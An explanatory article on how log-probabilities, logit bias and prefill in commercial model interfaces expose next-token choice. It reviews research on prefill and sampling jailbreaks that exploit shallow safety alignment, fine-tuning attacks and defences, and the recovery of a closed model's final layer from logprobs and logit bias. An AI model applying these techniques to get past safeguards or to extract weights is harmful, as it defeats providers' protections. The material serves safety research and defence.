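# Log-probabilities, logit bias and assistant prefill in commercial model interfaces, and what restricting them does for safety

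## How an interface exposes the choice of the next token

Log-probabilities, logit bias and assistant prefill are features of the programming interfaces through which companies sell access to large language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every candidate in its vocabulary. Log-probabilities, or logprobs, show the caller some of those scores as probabilities. Logit bias lets the caller change the scores. Prefill lets the caller write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use these features for routine work such as sorting documents or producing data in a fixed format.

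In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined logprobs with logit bias to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Prefill worries safety researchers because a reply that opens with words of agreement tends to continue complying, even where the model would otherwise have refused. How much a provider gains by restricting any of these features depends on which part of the computation the feature exposes or changes.

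### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer, a fixed piece of software that comes with the model, first cuts the text into tokens. According to Carlini and colleagues, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for Meta's first Llama models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Tokens can include spaces, so "time" has one token number when it stands alone and another when a space comes before it, according to OpenAI's help page on logit bias. So a caller who wants to act on a word often has to act on more than one token.

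From the whole sequence so far, the model computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes the context. A final layer, which is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies the hidden state and yields one raw score per token. These raw scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$z = W\,g(s), \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

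Here $s$ is the text so far, $g(s)$ the hidden state, $W$ the final layer and $z_i$ the logit of token $i$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities. It also gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero.

In this toy example, a safety-trained model receives a request it normally refuses, and only four tokens can open its reply. One begins a refusal, one begins a compliant answer, and two begin something else. The last column of the table gives each token's logprob, which is the natural logarithm of its probability.

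| First token of the reply | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal opener | 6 | 403.4 | 0.990 | −0.010 |
| Compliant opener | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0067 | −5.010 |
| Third token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | −6.010 |
| Fourth token | −1 | 0.37 | 0.0009 | −7.010 |

The refusal opener leads the compliant one by 5 logits, which makes it $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely.

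### Picking one token

Decoding picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the reply in the example opens with a refusal every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the compliant opener comes up about once in 150 replies. With either method, the software appends the chosen token to the sequence, and the model computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the chosen token is one that ends the reply. Because each token becomes part of the input to all later choices, the first few have a considerable influence on the rest of the reply.

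Most interfaces have offered some settings for this draw. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 2, the probability of the refusal opener falls from 0.990 to 0.86 and that of the compliant opener rises to 0.07. At 0.5, the probability of the refusal opener rises above 0.9999. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, explains that sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero, and that all tokens become equally likely as the temperature grows without limit. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely, and no temperature rules them out. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) says this is why practitioners nearly always combine temperature with a cut-off.

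The simplest cut-off is top-K sampling, which keeps only the K most probable next tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With K set to 2, the example keeps only the refusal opener at 0.993 and the compliant opener at 0.007. A related method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, top-p would keep only the refusal opener, because its probability alone exceeds the threshold.

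Decoding access is any ability of a caller, beyond writing the prompt, to see or influence how the next token is chosen. Temperature and top-K are mild forms of it because they apply the same rule to every token and cannot change the tokens' ranking by probability. If the model is more likely to open with a refusal than with a compliant phrase, no temperature setting will reverse that order.

### Read access: logprobs

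An interface that returns logprobs gives the caller read access, which reveals part of the distribution without changing it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, defines one setting that returns the logprob of each token in the reply and another that adds up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, with their logprobs. In the toy example, a caller who asked for the top 2 would receive −0.010 for the refusal opener and −5.010 for the compliant one, and could work out that all other tokens have a combined probability of about a third of one percent.

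Written out, a logprob is the logit minus a term that is the same for every token at that position:

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The shared term cancels when the caller subtracts one logprob from another. Here, −0.010 minus −5.010 is 5, the gap between the two logits. Logprobs therefore reveal the logits of every token the provider lists, up to a single unknown constant.

The logprobs of successive tokens also sum to the logprob of the whole passage, so they can be used to calculate how likely a model is to produce a passage, even if it doesn't appear in a given reply. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) used such sums on an open-weight Llama model and a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model would reproduce the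 passage word for word about one time in seven. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gave a slightly different text, so a test that used only greedy decoding would have missed the exact copy.

Developers ordinarily use logprobs to measure how confident a model is in a classification. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, a model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* recommends sending an item to a human reviewer when the probabilities of the two leading labels are too close. A confident answer can still be wrong. In another test in the OpenAI tutorial, the model was more than 99% confident that an article contained enough information to answer a question, although the article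 only partly covered it.

A caller without logprobs can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same request many times and counting, as long as the interface samples its replies. Rare tokens require many samples. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability 0.01 at least once takes about 300 samples, and that a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes around 100,000. By the same formula, a caller would need about 450 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the compliant opener in the example at least once, whereas a single request with logprobs returns its value directly. Withdrawing logprobs therefore greatly increases the number of requests needed to estimate the distribution, but doesn't make estimating it impossible.

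The probabilities an interface reports may also differ from those the sampler used. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, one customer reports that the listed values leave out special tokens, such as the one that begins a function call, even when these have a substantial chance of coming next. This is a customer's informal account, so it is weak evidence about how the service works.

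### Write access to the scores: logit bias

Logit bias is a number that the caller adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the sampler picks one. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 for each token and advises that the extremes should amount to a ban or to exclusive selection. If $b_i$ is the bias on token $i$, the new distribution is:

$$P_b(i) = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

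Suppose the caller adds 6 to the compliant opener's logit, raising it from 1 to 7, one point above the refusal opener's 6. The compliant opener's probability rises from 0.0067 to about 0.73, and the refusal opener's falls from 0.990 to about 0.27, although its logit is unchanged. The odds between the two openers shift by a factor of $e^6$, about 403. Logit bias lets the caller change individual scores, so unlike temperature, it can reverse the order of the tokens.

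Everyday uses of logit bias are modest. OpenAI's help page gives the example of generating text for a microwave recipe site, where the word "microwave" should appear. A bias of 1 on that token often failed to produce the word, 5 worked, and 10 made it appear too often. This happens because the bias applies at every position in the reply, so a bias strong enough to force a word once keeps making it more likely afterwards. Logit bias is therefore a clumsy way to get a particular sentence at a particular place.

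A provider can compute the reported logprobs before or after it adds the bias. In the interface that Carlini and colleagues analysed, the provider added the bias first. The caller in the toy example would then see −0.31 for the compliant opener instead of the unbiased −5.01. Together, the two features revealed more than either did alone, because a caller could use the bias to lift a low-ranked token into the short list of tokens whose logprobs the interface returned. If the provider reports unbiased values, the caller can still steer the reply but can no longer use the bias to reveal the scores of tokens outside that list.

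### Write access to the reply: prefill

Prefill changes the text the model continues without changing how it scores tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running models, explains that every chat model continues a sequence of tokens. The software turns the conversation into one long sequence, with marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn starts and stops. Normally this sequence ends right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates the rest. With prefill, the caller's own text follows that marker, and the software omits the marker that would close the turn. The model then continues from the caller's last word as if it had written the opening itself.

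Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, state this formally. Without prefill, the model draws its first token from a distribution that depends only on the request $x$. With a prefill of $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_k$, its own writing starts at position $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k)$$

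In the toy example, a caller who prefills the compliant opener skips the choice among the four tokens. The probabilities of 0.990 and 0.0067 are unchanged, but the model does not sample from them, and the first token it chooses is the second token of a reply that has already begun to comply. Prefill rules out a refusal at the first position, whereas a bias of +6 left it a chance of about one in four. The model can still refuse later, because it samples each further token from its unaltered distribution. Whether it does depends on how it was trained to continue after such an opening. Struppek and colleagues note that the method is particularly effective against shallow alignment, which is safety training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

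Most prefills have nothing to do with refusals. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for an earlier generation of its models, suggests starting the reply with an opening brace. The model then writes the data object that a program expects, without first adding a polite sentence that would break the program.

### System prompts, structured outputs and forced tool use

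Several other features that shape a reply are easily confused with decoding access. A system prompt, for example, consists of standing instructions placed before the conversation. It can change the logits substantially, but only through the model's own processing of the text. Even if a caller instructs the model to comply with every request, the token that opens a refusal may still have a probability of 0.990.

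Structured outputs are closer to logit bias. The caller supplies a schema, a formal description of the shape the reply must have, and the provider's software enforces it during decoding. Together AI's *Structured outputs* explains that at each step the engine works out which tokens would keep the reply valid and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. If the schema requires an opening brace, and the third token in the example is that brace, its probability rises from 0.0025 to 1. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, describes the technique as applying a bias to the scores. However, the caller supplies only the schema, while the engine works out which tokens to exclude and leaves the model's ranking of the valid tokens unchanged.

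The boundary is a little blurred, since a schema can dictate some of the wording by requiring a field to hold one fixed value. Providers can also make an exception for safety. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so it may not match the requested format.

Forced tool use lets the caller fix the kind of reply the model gives. A tool is a function that the caller's program makes available, such as one that looks up the weather. OpenAI lets the caller require the model to call some tool, or one named tool, instead of answering in prose. The model still writes the arguments it passes to the tool. Forcing the call is convenient for a program that needs a weather lookup before it can continue. It is closer to prefill than a system prompt is, because it takes away part of the model's choice about how to begin.

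### Who holds these powers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, has full decoding access because the logits are in their own computer's memory. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents options that return the unprocessed logit of every vocabulary token at every step, and others that add a bias to any token or sequence of tokens. Prefill requires one more setting. The developer cannot turn any of this off after release. A safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests and replies, offers little protection here because the user can leave it out.

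A closed model computes the same logits on the provider's machines, but the user receives only what the interface returns. The provider decides whether to return 20 logprobs or none, whether to accept a bias, and whether a conversation may end in the middle of the assistant's turn. None of these decisions changes the model, so the compliant opener in the example keeps its probability of 0.0067 whether or not a caller can see it, raise it or skip past it. Access can also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists prefill among the settings that now return an error, along with temperature, top-K and forced tool use, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepts a prefill.

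## What safety training changes in the next-token distribution

A tester who reads only the most probable reply to each request will see nothing but refusals from the safety-trained model in the toy example. The compliant opener is still in the distribution, though, and decoding access gives a caller several ways to reach it. What the caller gains depends on what the model writes next. The probability of a whole harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

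$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the harmful reply and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product very small by lowering the probability of the first token alone. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but a caller who forces that token, or samples until it appears, gets the rest of the answer about as readily as without the training. If training has also made the continuation improbable, the model goes back to refusing after the first token, so forcing it achieves little.

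### Suppressed answers that came back in 2023

Research from 2023 suggested that harmful continuations often remained probable after safety training. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, showed that changing ordinary sampling settings could bring back suppressed answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model. It succeeded on 84.3% of the requests in the 2023 paper's test set and 54.9% of those in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Under default settings, the model gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI. The attack draws many samples, so these rates are higher than the chance of a harmful answer in any single reply.

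In *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) forced models to output low-ranked tokens. They put 50 harmful requests to five open-weight models (Yi-34B, Vicuna-13B and three sizes of Llama 2) and obtained harmful answers to 92% on the first attempt and 98% within five. They also attacked three OpenAI models whose interface listed only the five most probable tokens, with a success rate of 76% for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 46% for text-davinci-003. The same five-token limit hampered the attack much more on Llama 2 70B, where the success rate was only 8%, although adding a prefill raised it to 66%.

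On Llama 2 70B, forcing only the first token produced a full harmful answer to 26 of the 50 requests, compared with 47 for the complete method, so some resistance already extended past the first token in 2023.

### Comparing a model with its untrained counterpart

Qi and colleagues gave the pattern a name, shallow safety alignment, and a way to measure it. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

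$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on tokens that are improbable under $Q$. Suppose the base version of the toy model gives the four openers probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The safety-trained model's divergence from it at the first position is then about 2.2, nearly all of it from the refusal opener, which training made ten times as likely. If both models give every token the same probability at the twentieth position, the divergence there is zero.

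To apply this to harmful answers, the researchers generated answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For each position in an answer, they gave the aligned and base models the instruction and all the preceding tokens, and computed the divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned model's predictions were much like the base model's.

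The aligned models opened their refusals in a very uniform way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions, and Gemma used a single phrase on 96.7%. In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues placed refusal phrases of this kind at the start of the base models' replies. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore reach a good safety score by changing only the first few tokens of a reply.

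### Why the change stops early

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In supervised training, a model imitates answers written by people, and people do not naturally write a reply that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

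Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why safety training mainly changes the start of a refusal. The standard loss for a token is minus its logprob, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's own logit is $P - 1$. The gradient therefore has a magnitude of 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, and 0.90 for a token with probability 0.10. In a refusal, the low-probability tokens are at the start. Once those are in place, the base model can already complete the refusal, so training on the later tokens changes it little.

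Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers an idealised case in which the base model gives every token after some position a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. The gradient of its predictions there is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the model's parameters. Real models fit this assumption only roughly. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, so training still pushes on later tokens at half the maximum strength. The researchers accept that their measurements support a softer version of the assumption. The argument explains why training concentrates on early tokens, but it doesn't imply that training has no effect on later ones.

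### Training on replies that recover from a bad start

If the fault lies in what the model never sees in training, the natural remedy is to show it. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. In half of the training draws the model learned to give the refusal straight away. In the other half it first received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse, which means raising

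$$P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

for many values of $k$, the number of harmful tokens already in place. The resulting text is incoherent, since an instruction stops mid-sentence and a refusal follows. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, so that it would not forget how to be useful.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat after its ordinary safety training, because Meta had not published the full training pipeline. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions in harmful answers, as intended. Attack success rates changed as follows.

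| Attack and test set | Before (%) | After recovery training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens, HEx-PHI | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens, HEx-PHI | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
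| Optimised text added to the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The training reduced usefulness only slightly. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. On HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell by the largest proportion for prefill attacks, but these most resemble the new training examples, and every prefill length tested was within the range used in training. Attacks through the prompt still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to the defence. Their experiment is good evidence that training can change the depth of alignment, but weaker evidence about how well such a model would withstand a determined attacker.

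### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Shallow alignment also helps explain why customers can undo safety training with so little fine-tuning (further training on their own data) when a provider allows it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, its attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its next-token distribution had changed most at the first few tokens.

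They then designed a training objective that holds those tokens in place:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

In this formula $y$ is the customer's desired reply, $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the objective holds position $t$ to the original aligned model. The objective multiplies the ordinary training gradient at each position by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model's probability for the token rises above the aligned model's. Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all others. Once a token's probability has grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, its weight is 0.24 where $\beta$ is 2, but still 0.95 where $\beta$ is 0.1. Training can therefore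 keep changing the body of the reply long after it has lost most of its effect on the opening.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9% for Llama and 81.6% for Gemma. The constrained objective reduced these rates to 4.6% and 1.9%. It also reduced the success rates of two other fine-tuning attacks from between 79.5% and 90.9% to between 1.9% and 10.9%. Harmless fine-tuning became safer too. Training Llama to summarise dialogues had unintentionally raised its attack success rate to 23.4%, and the constraint lowered that to 3.2% while keeping the summaries almost as good. Performance dropped more on school mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

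*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) soon defeated this defence, reporting a 92.11% success rate against Llama-2-7B with the constraint in force. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *No, of course I can!* why protecting the opening of a response can be insufficient. Their fine-tuning attack left most of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's initial refusals intact, so the model would pass a check on its first few tokens, but the share of harmful answers that followed a refusal rose from 3.67% to 65%.

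### What later work confirmed and qualified

Kazdan and colleagues also give one of the clearest confirmations of the original finding, showing that almost all of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety depended on how its reply began. Before any attack, the model opened with a refusal on 90.67% of harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer 3.67% of the time when the researchers forced it to open with a refusal, and 87% of the time when they forced it to open some other way.

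Other groups have since repeated the measurement along the length of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training scheme with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged scheme suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged scheme. The standard method's effect at these positions was therefore weaker but not absent, which fits the partial resistance that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 2.

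*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues. Its method trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer, and the divergence between the safety-trained and untrained versions spreads over that assessment. In models that reason before they reply, the first token of the visible answer may come after thousands of others. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on the hidden states of such models to estimate how strongly they were heading towards a refusal. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-thinking, showed little or no drop. Refusal in reasoning models can therefore fail at the end of the reasoning as well as in the first few tokens.

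Lyu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to measuring safety by depth. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. The passage could redirect the reply even after a long stretch of refusing, so a model with a deep refusal could still fail if it tends to continue whatever text came last. They propose training the model to recover from harmful text at any position, which extends the recovery examples of 2024.

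There is some reason to think models already hold information that such training could use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that harmful and harmless replies become easier to distinguish using a model's internal state as the reply gets longer, provided that state is read at special marker tokens inserted into the text. Information that the reply is harmful seems to be present well after the opening, even when the next-token distribution barely reflects it.

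### Where a fixed opening disrupts refusal

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) looked for the point inside the network at which a compliant opening defeats a refusal. In four open-weight models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, a short, fixed prefill cut refusal rates from 63–100% to 5% or less. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden state at the end of the request. Harmful requests that the models went on to answer scored between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1, about as high as the ones they refused.

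Part of this result follows from the architecture. The prefill cannot alter the model's hidden state for the request, because the model computes that state before it processes the prefill. However, the high scores show that the models distinguished the requests from harmless ones.

Kwon then added the internal signal for harm back into Qwen2.5-1.5B at different positions within a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. The first half of this window ended after roughly the first seven tokens that the model wrote itself. Adding the signal over that half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as much as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over only the second half restored refusal in 6% of cases, even at double strength, and adding it at only the first generated position restored refusal in 9%. This agrees with Qi and colleagues that the opening is important, but places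 the weak point in a run of several tokens instead of a single one.

Kwon found no single part of the network responsible. Switching off any one attention head, a component that carries information between positions, left refusal fully intact. Blocking attention from the early reply to the prefill raised refusal from 3% to 24%, whereas refusal was 1% when an equal amount of attention was blocked elsewhere. In the base model, which has no safety training, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently, which is the basis of Lyu and colleagues' theory.

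The main limitation is model size, because Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two small models. In the safety-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the prefill was less effective, and the model still refused 24% of requests. Blocking attention did not clearly restore refusal there. A check on a 14-billion-parameter model covered only part of the mechanism. The same few tokens may not be decisive in the much larger models that companies sell.

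### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

A safety-trained model may still be able to produce dangerous answers if someone forces the right token, but this evidence does not prove it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims that safety training lowers the probability of harmful output but leaves the capability in place. It infers this from studies of how reinforcement learning affects other skills, and does not test the claim directly on harmful knowledge.

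A low-ranked token is very weak evidence by itself that a model has learned the answer. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so even a model trained on no chemistry would give some probability to the opening of a chemical recipe. Two models can have identical logprobs at the first position, with a compliant opener at 0.0067. That opener may lead to a correct answer that training has suppressed in one model, and to a fluent but made-up one in the other, which never learned the answer.

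Attack success rates don't show whether a model knows the true answer either, since a judge can mark an answer as harmful without knowing whether it would work. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the model knows the answer. Their human reviewers compared replies with sample answers for relevance, completeness and clarity, and many of the 50 requests asked for insults, conspiracy claims or manipulative messages, which require no hidden facts. In their one check against known facts, Llama 2 70B refused to give three of the researchers' email addresses until they forced it, and then produced all three correctly. This is an instance of suppressed information, but the sample is tiny, and a model might guess a university address from a name and an employer.

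For a better test, the correct answer has to be known in advance. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, then used eight kinds of jailbreak (a method for getting past refusals) and marked the answers. They define the tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost once the model does answer:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

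The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets past its refusals. It reached 92% for one method that rewrites the request, so most of the answers that method obtained were fluent but wrong. Fine-tuning the refusal away barely reduced accuracy on the same subjects, so the model still had the knowledge and the rewriting caused the errors. A wrong answer to a jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

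Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions. The average loss was 33.1% of normal accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference, because 19 of the 28 used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Accuracy fell less on questions that mostly tested recall than on those that needed reasoning, with average losses of 12.0% on the biology recall set and 21.8% on the hardest reasoning set.

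Both studies changed the prompt, and Nikolić and colleagues also used fine-tuning, so neither measured how forcing tokens affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when a jailbreak added more text, which suggests that a short prefill would reduce it only slightly. Repeatedly forcing improbable tokens could reduce it more, and Zhang and colleagues expected quality to fall if an attacker forced too many.

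All the models in these accuracy tests could answer the questions before they learned to refuse. The results therefore apply only to suppressed knowledge, not to models that never learned the material. A forced opener could still make such a model reply confidently, but the model would have no stored answer to recover. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safest course may be to remove the harmful knowledge itself, by filtering the training data or by making the model unlearn it.

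## Recovering a model's final layer from log-probabilities and logit bias

In 2024 two groups independently showed that a caller who can read logprobs and set logit bias can work out the size of a closed model's hidden state. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the complete final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, for $4 and $12 in fees. Both groups relied on the shape of the matrix that turns hidden states into logits, and neither needed a model to answer a harmful request.

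### Why logits reveal the width of a model

The final layer $W$ has $l$ rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and $h$ columns, one for each number in the hidden state. This $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and it is much smaller than $l$. Meta's first Llama models, with their 32,000 tokens, had widths between 4,096 and 8,192. If $w_1$ to $w_h$ are the columns of $W$, and $g_1$ to $g_h$ are the numbers in the hidden state, the logits are:

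$$z = W g = g_1 w_1 + g_2 w_2 + \dots + g_h w_h$$

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns, so it lies in a subspace of only $h$ dimensions even though it has $l$ entries.

Suppose the hidden state of the toy model has two numbers, and the columns of $W$ are (2, 1, 1, −1) and (2, −1, −2, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) then gives the logits used so far: 6, 1, 0 and −1. Another request, with hidden state (1, 1), gives 4, 0, −1 and 0. A third, with hidden state (1, 2), gives 6, −1, −3 and 1, which is three times the second list, minus the first. Every further list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so someone who saw only the logits could conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

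For a real model, the caller collects logits for $n$ different prompts, with $n$ larger than $h$, and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the unknown hidden states. The rank of $Q$ is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. It can't exceed $h$, and it equals $h$ unless the hidden states or the columns of $W$ span fewer than $h$ dimensions, which Carlini and colleagues consider very unlikely.

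Rounding errors in a real model mean that no list is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore used a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions:

$$Q = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The singular values, which are the entries of $\Sigma$, measure how much of the data lies along each direction. About $h$ of them are large, and the rest are close to zero. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight research model with a width of 2,048, the number of large values rose to 2,048 as the number of prompts increased, then stayed there.

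The method gave the right width, to within one or two, for five of six open-weight models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states use only 757 directions at its default precision.

### From the width to the weights

The same decomposition yields the layer itself. The product $U\Sigma$ equals $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. The unknown part remains because a model with final layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g$ produces the same logits as the original:

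$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

In the toy model, doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first number of every hidden state would change nothing a caller can see. Carlini and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity always remains for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They can narrow it to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknowns. The computing time for this step can grow with the sixth power of the width, and they tried it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

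The ambiguity is small compared with what the caller learns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, $W$ holds about 410 million numbers and $G$ about 17 million. The researchers checked their results on open-weight models by choosing the $G$ that fitted best and comparing the recovered weights with the true ones. The typical error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer.

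### Reading the logits that an interface hides

No commercial interface known to the researchers returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's listed the logprobs of the five most probable tokens and let the caller add a bias to as many as 300. A large enough bias $B$ moves any token $i$ into the list. Let $R$ be the token that was most probable without the bias, and let $y$ stand for a logprob reported with the bias in force. The two values are:

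$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log S$$

Subtraction cancels the shared softmax sum $S$, as it does without a bias:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the toy example, a bias of 6 on the compliant opener gives it a reported logprob of −0.31 and the refusal opener one of −1.31. Subtracting the first from the second gives −1, and adding the bias of 6 gives 5, the true gap between the two logits. (Carlini and colleagues print the identity with the sign of $B$ reversed, which would give −7.) The method also works for tokens that the list would normally omit. If the interface showed only the top two tokens, a bias of 8 would bring the fourth into view, and the same calculation would give its true distance of 7 from the refusal opener.

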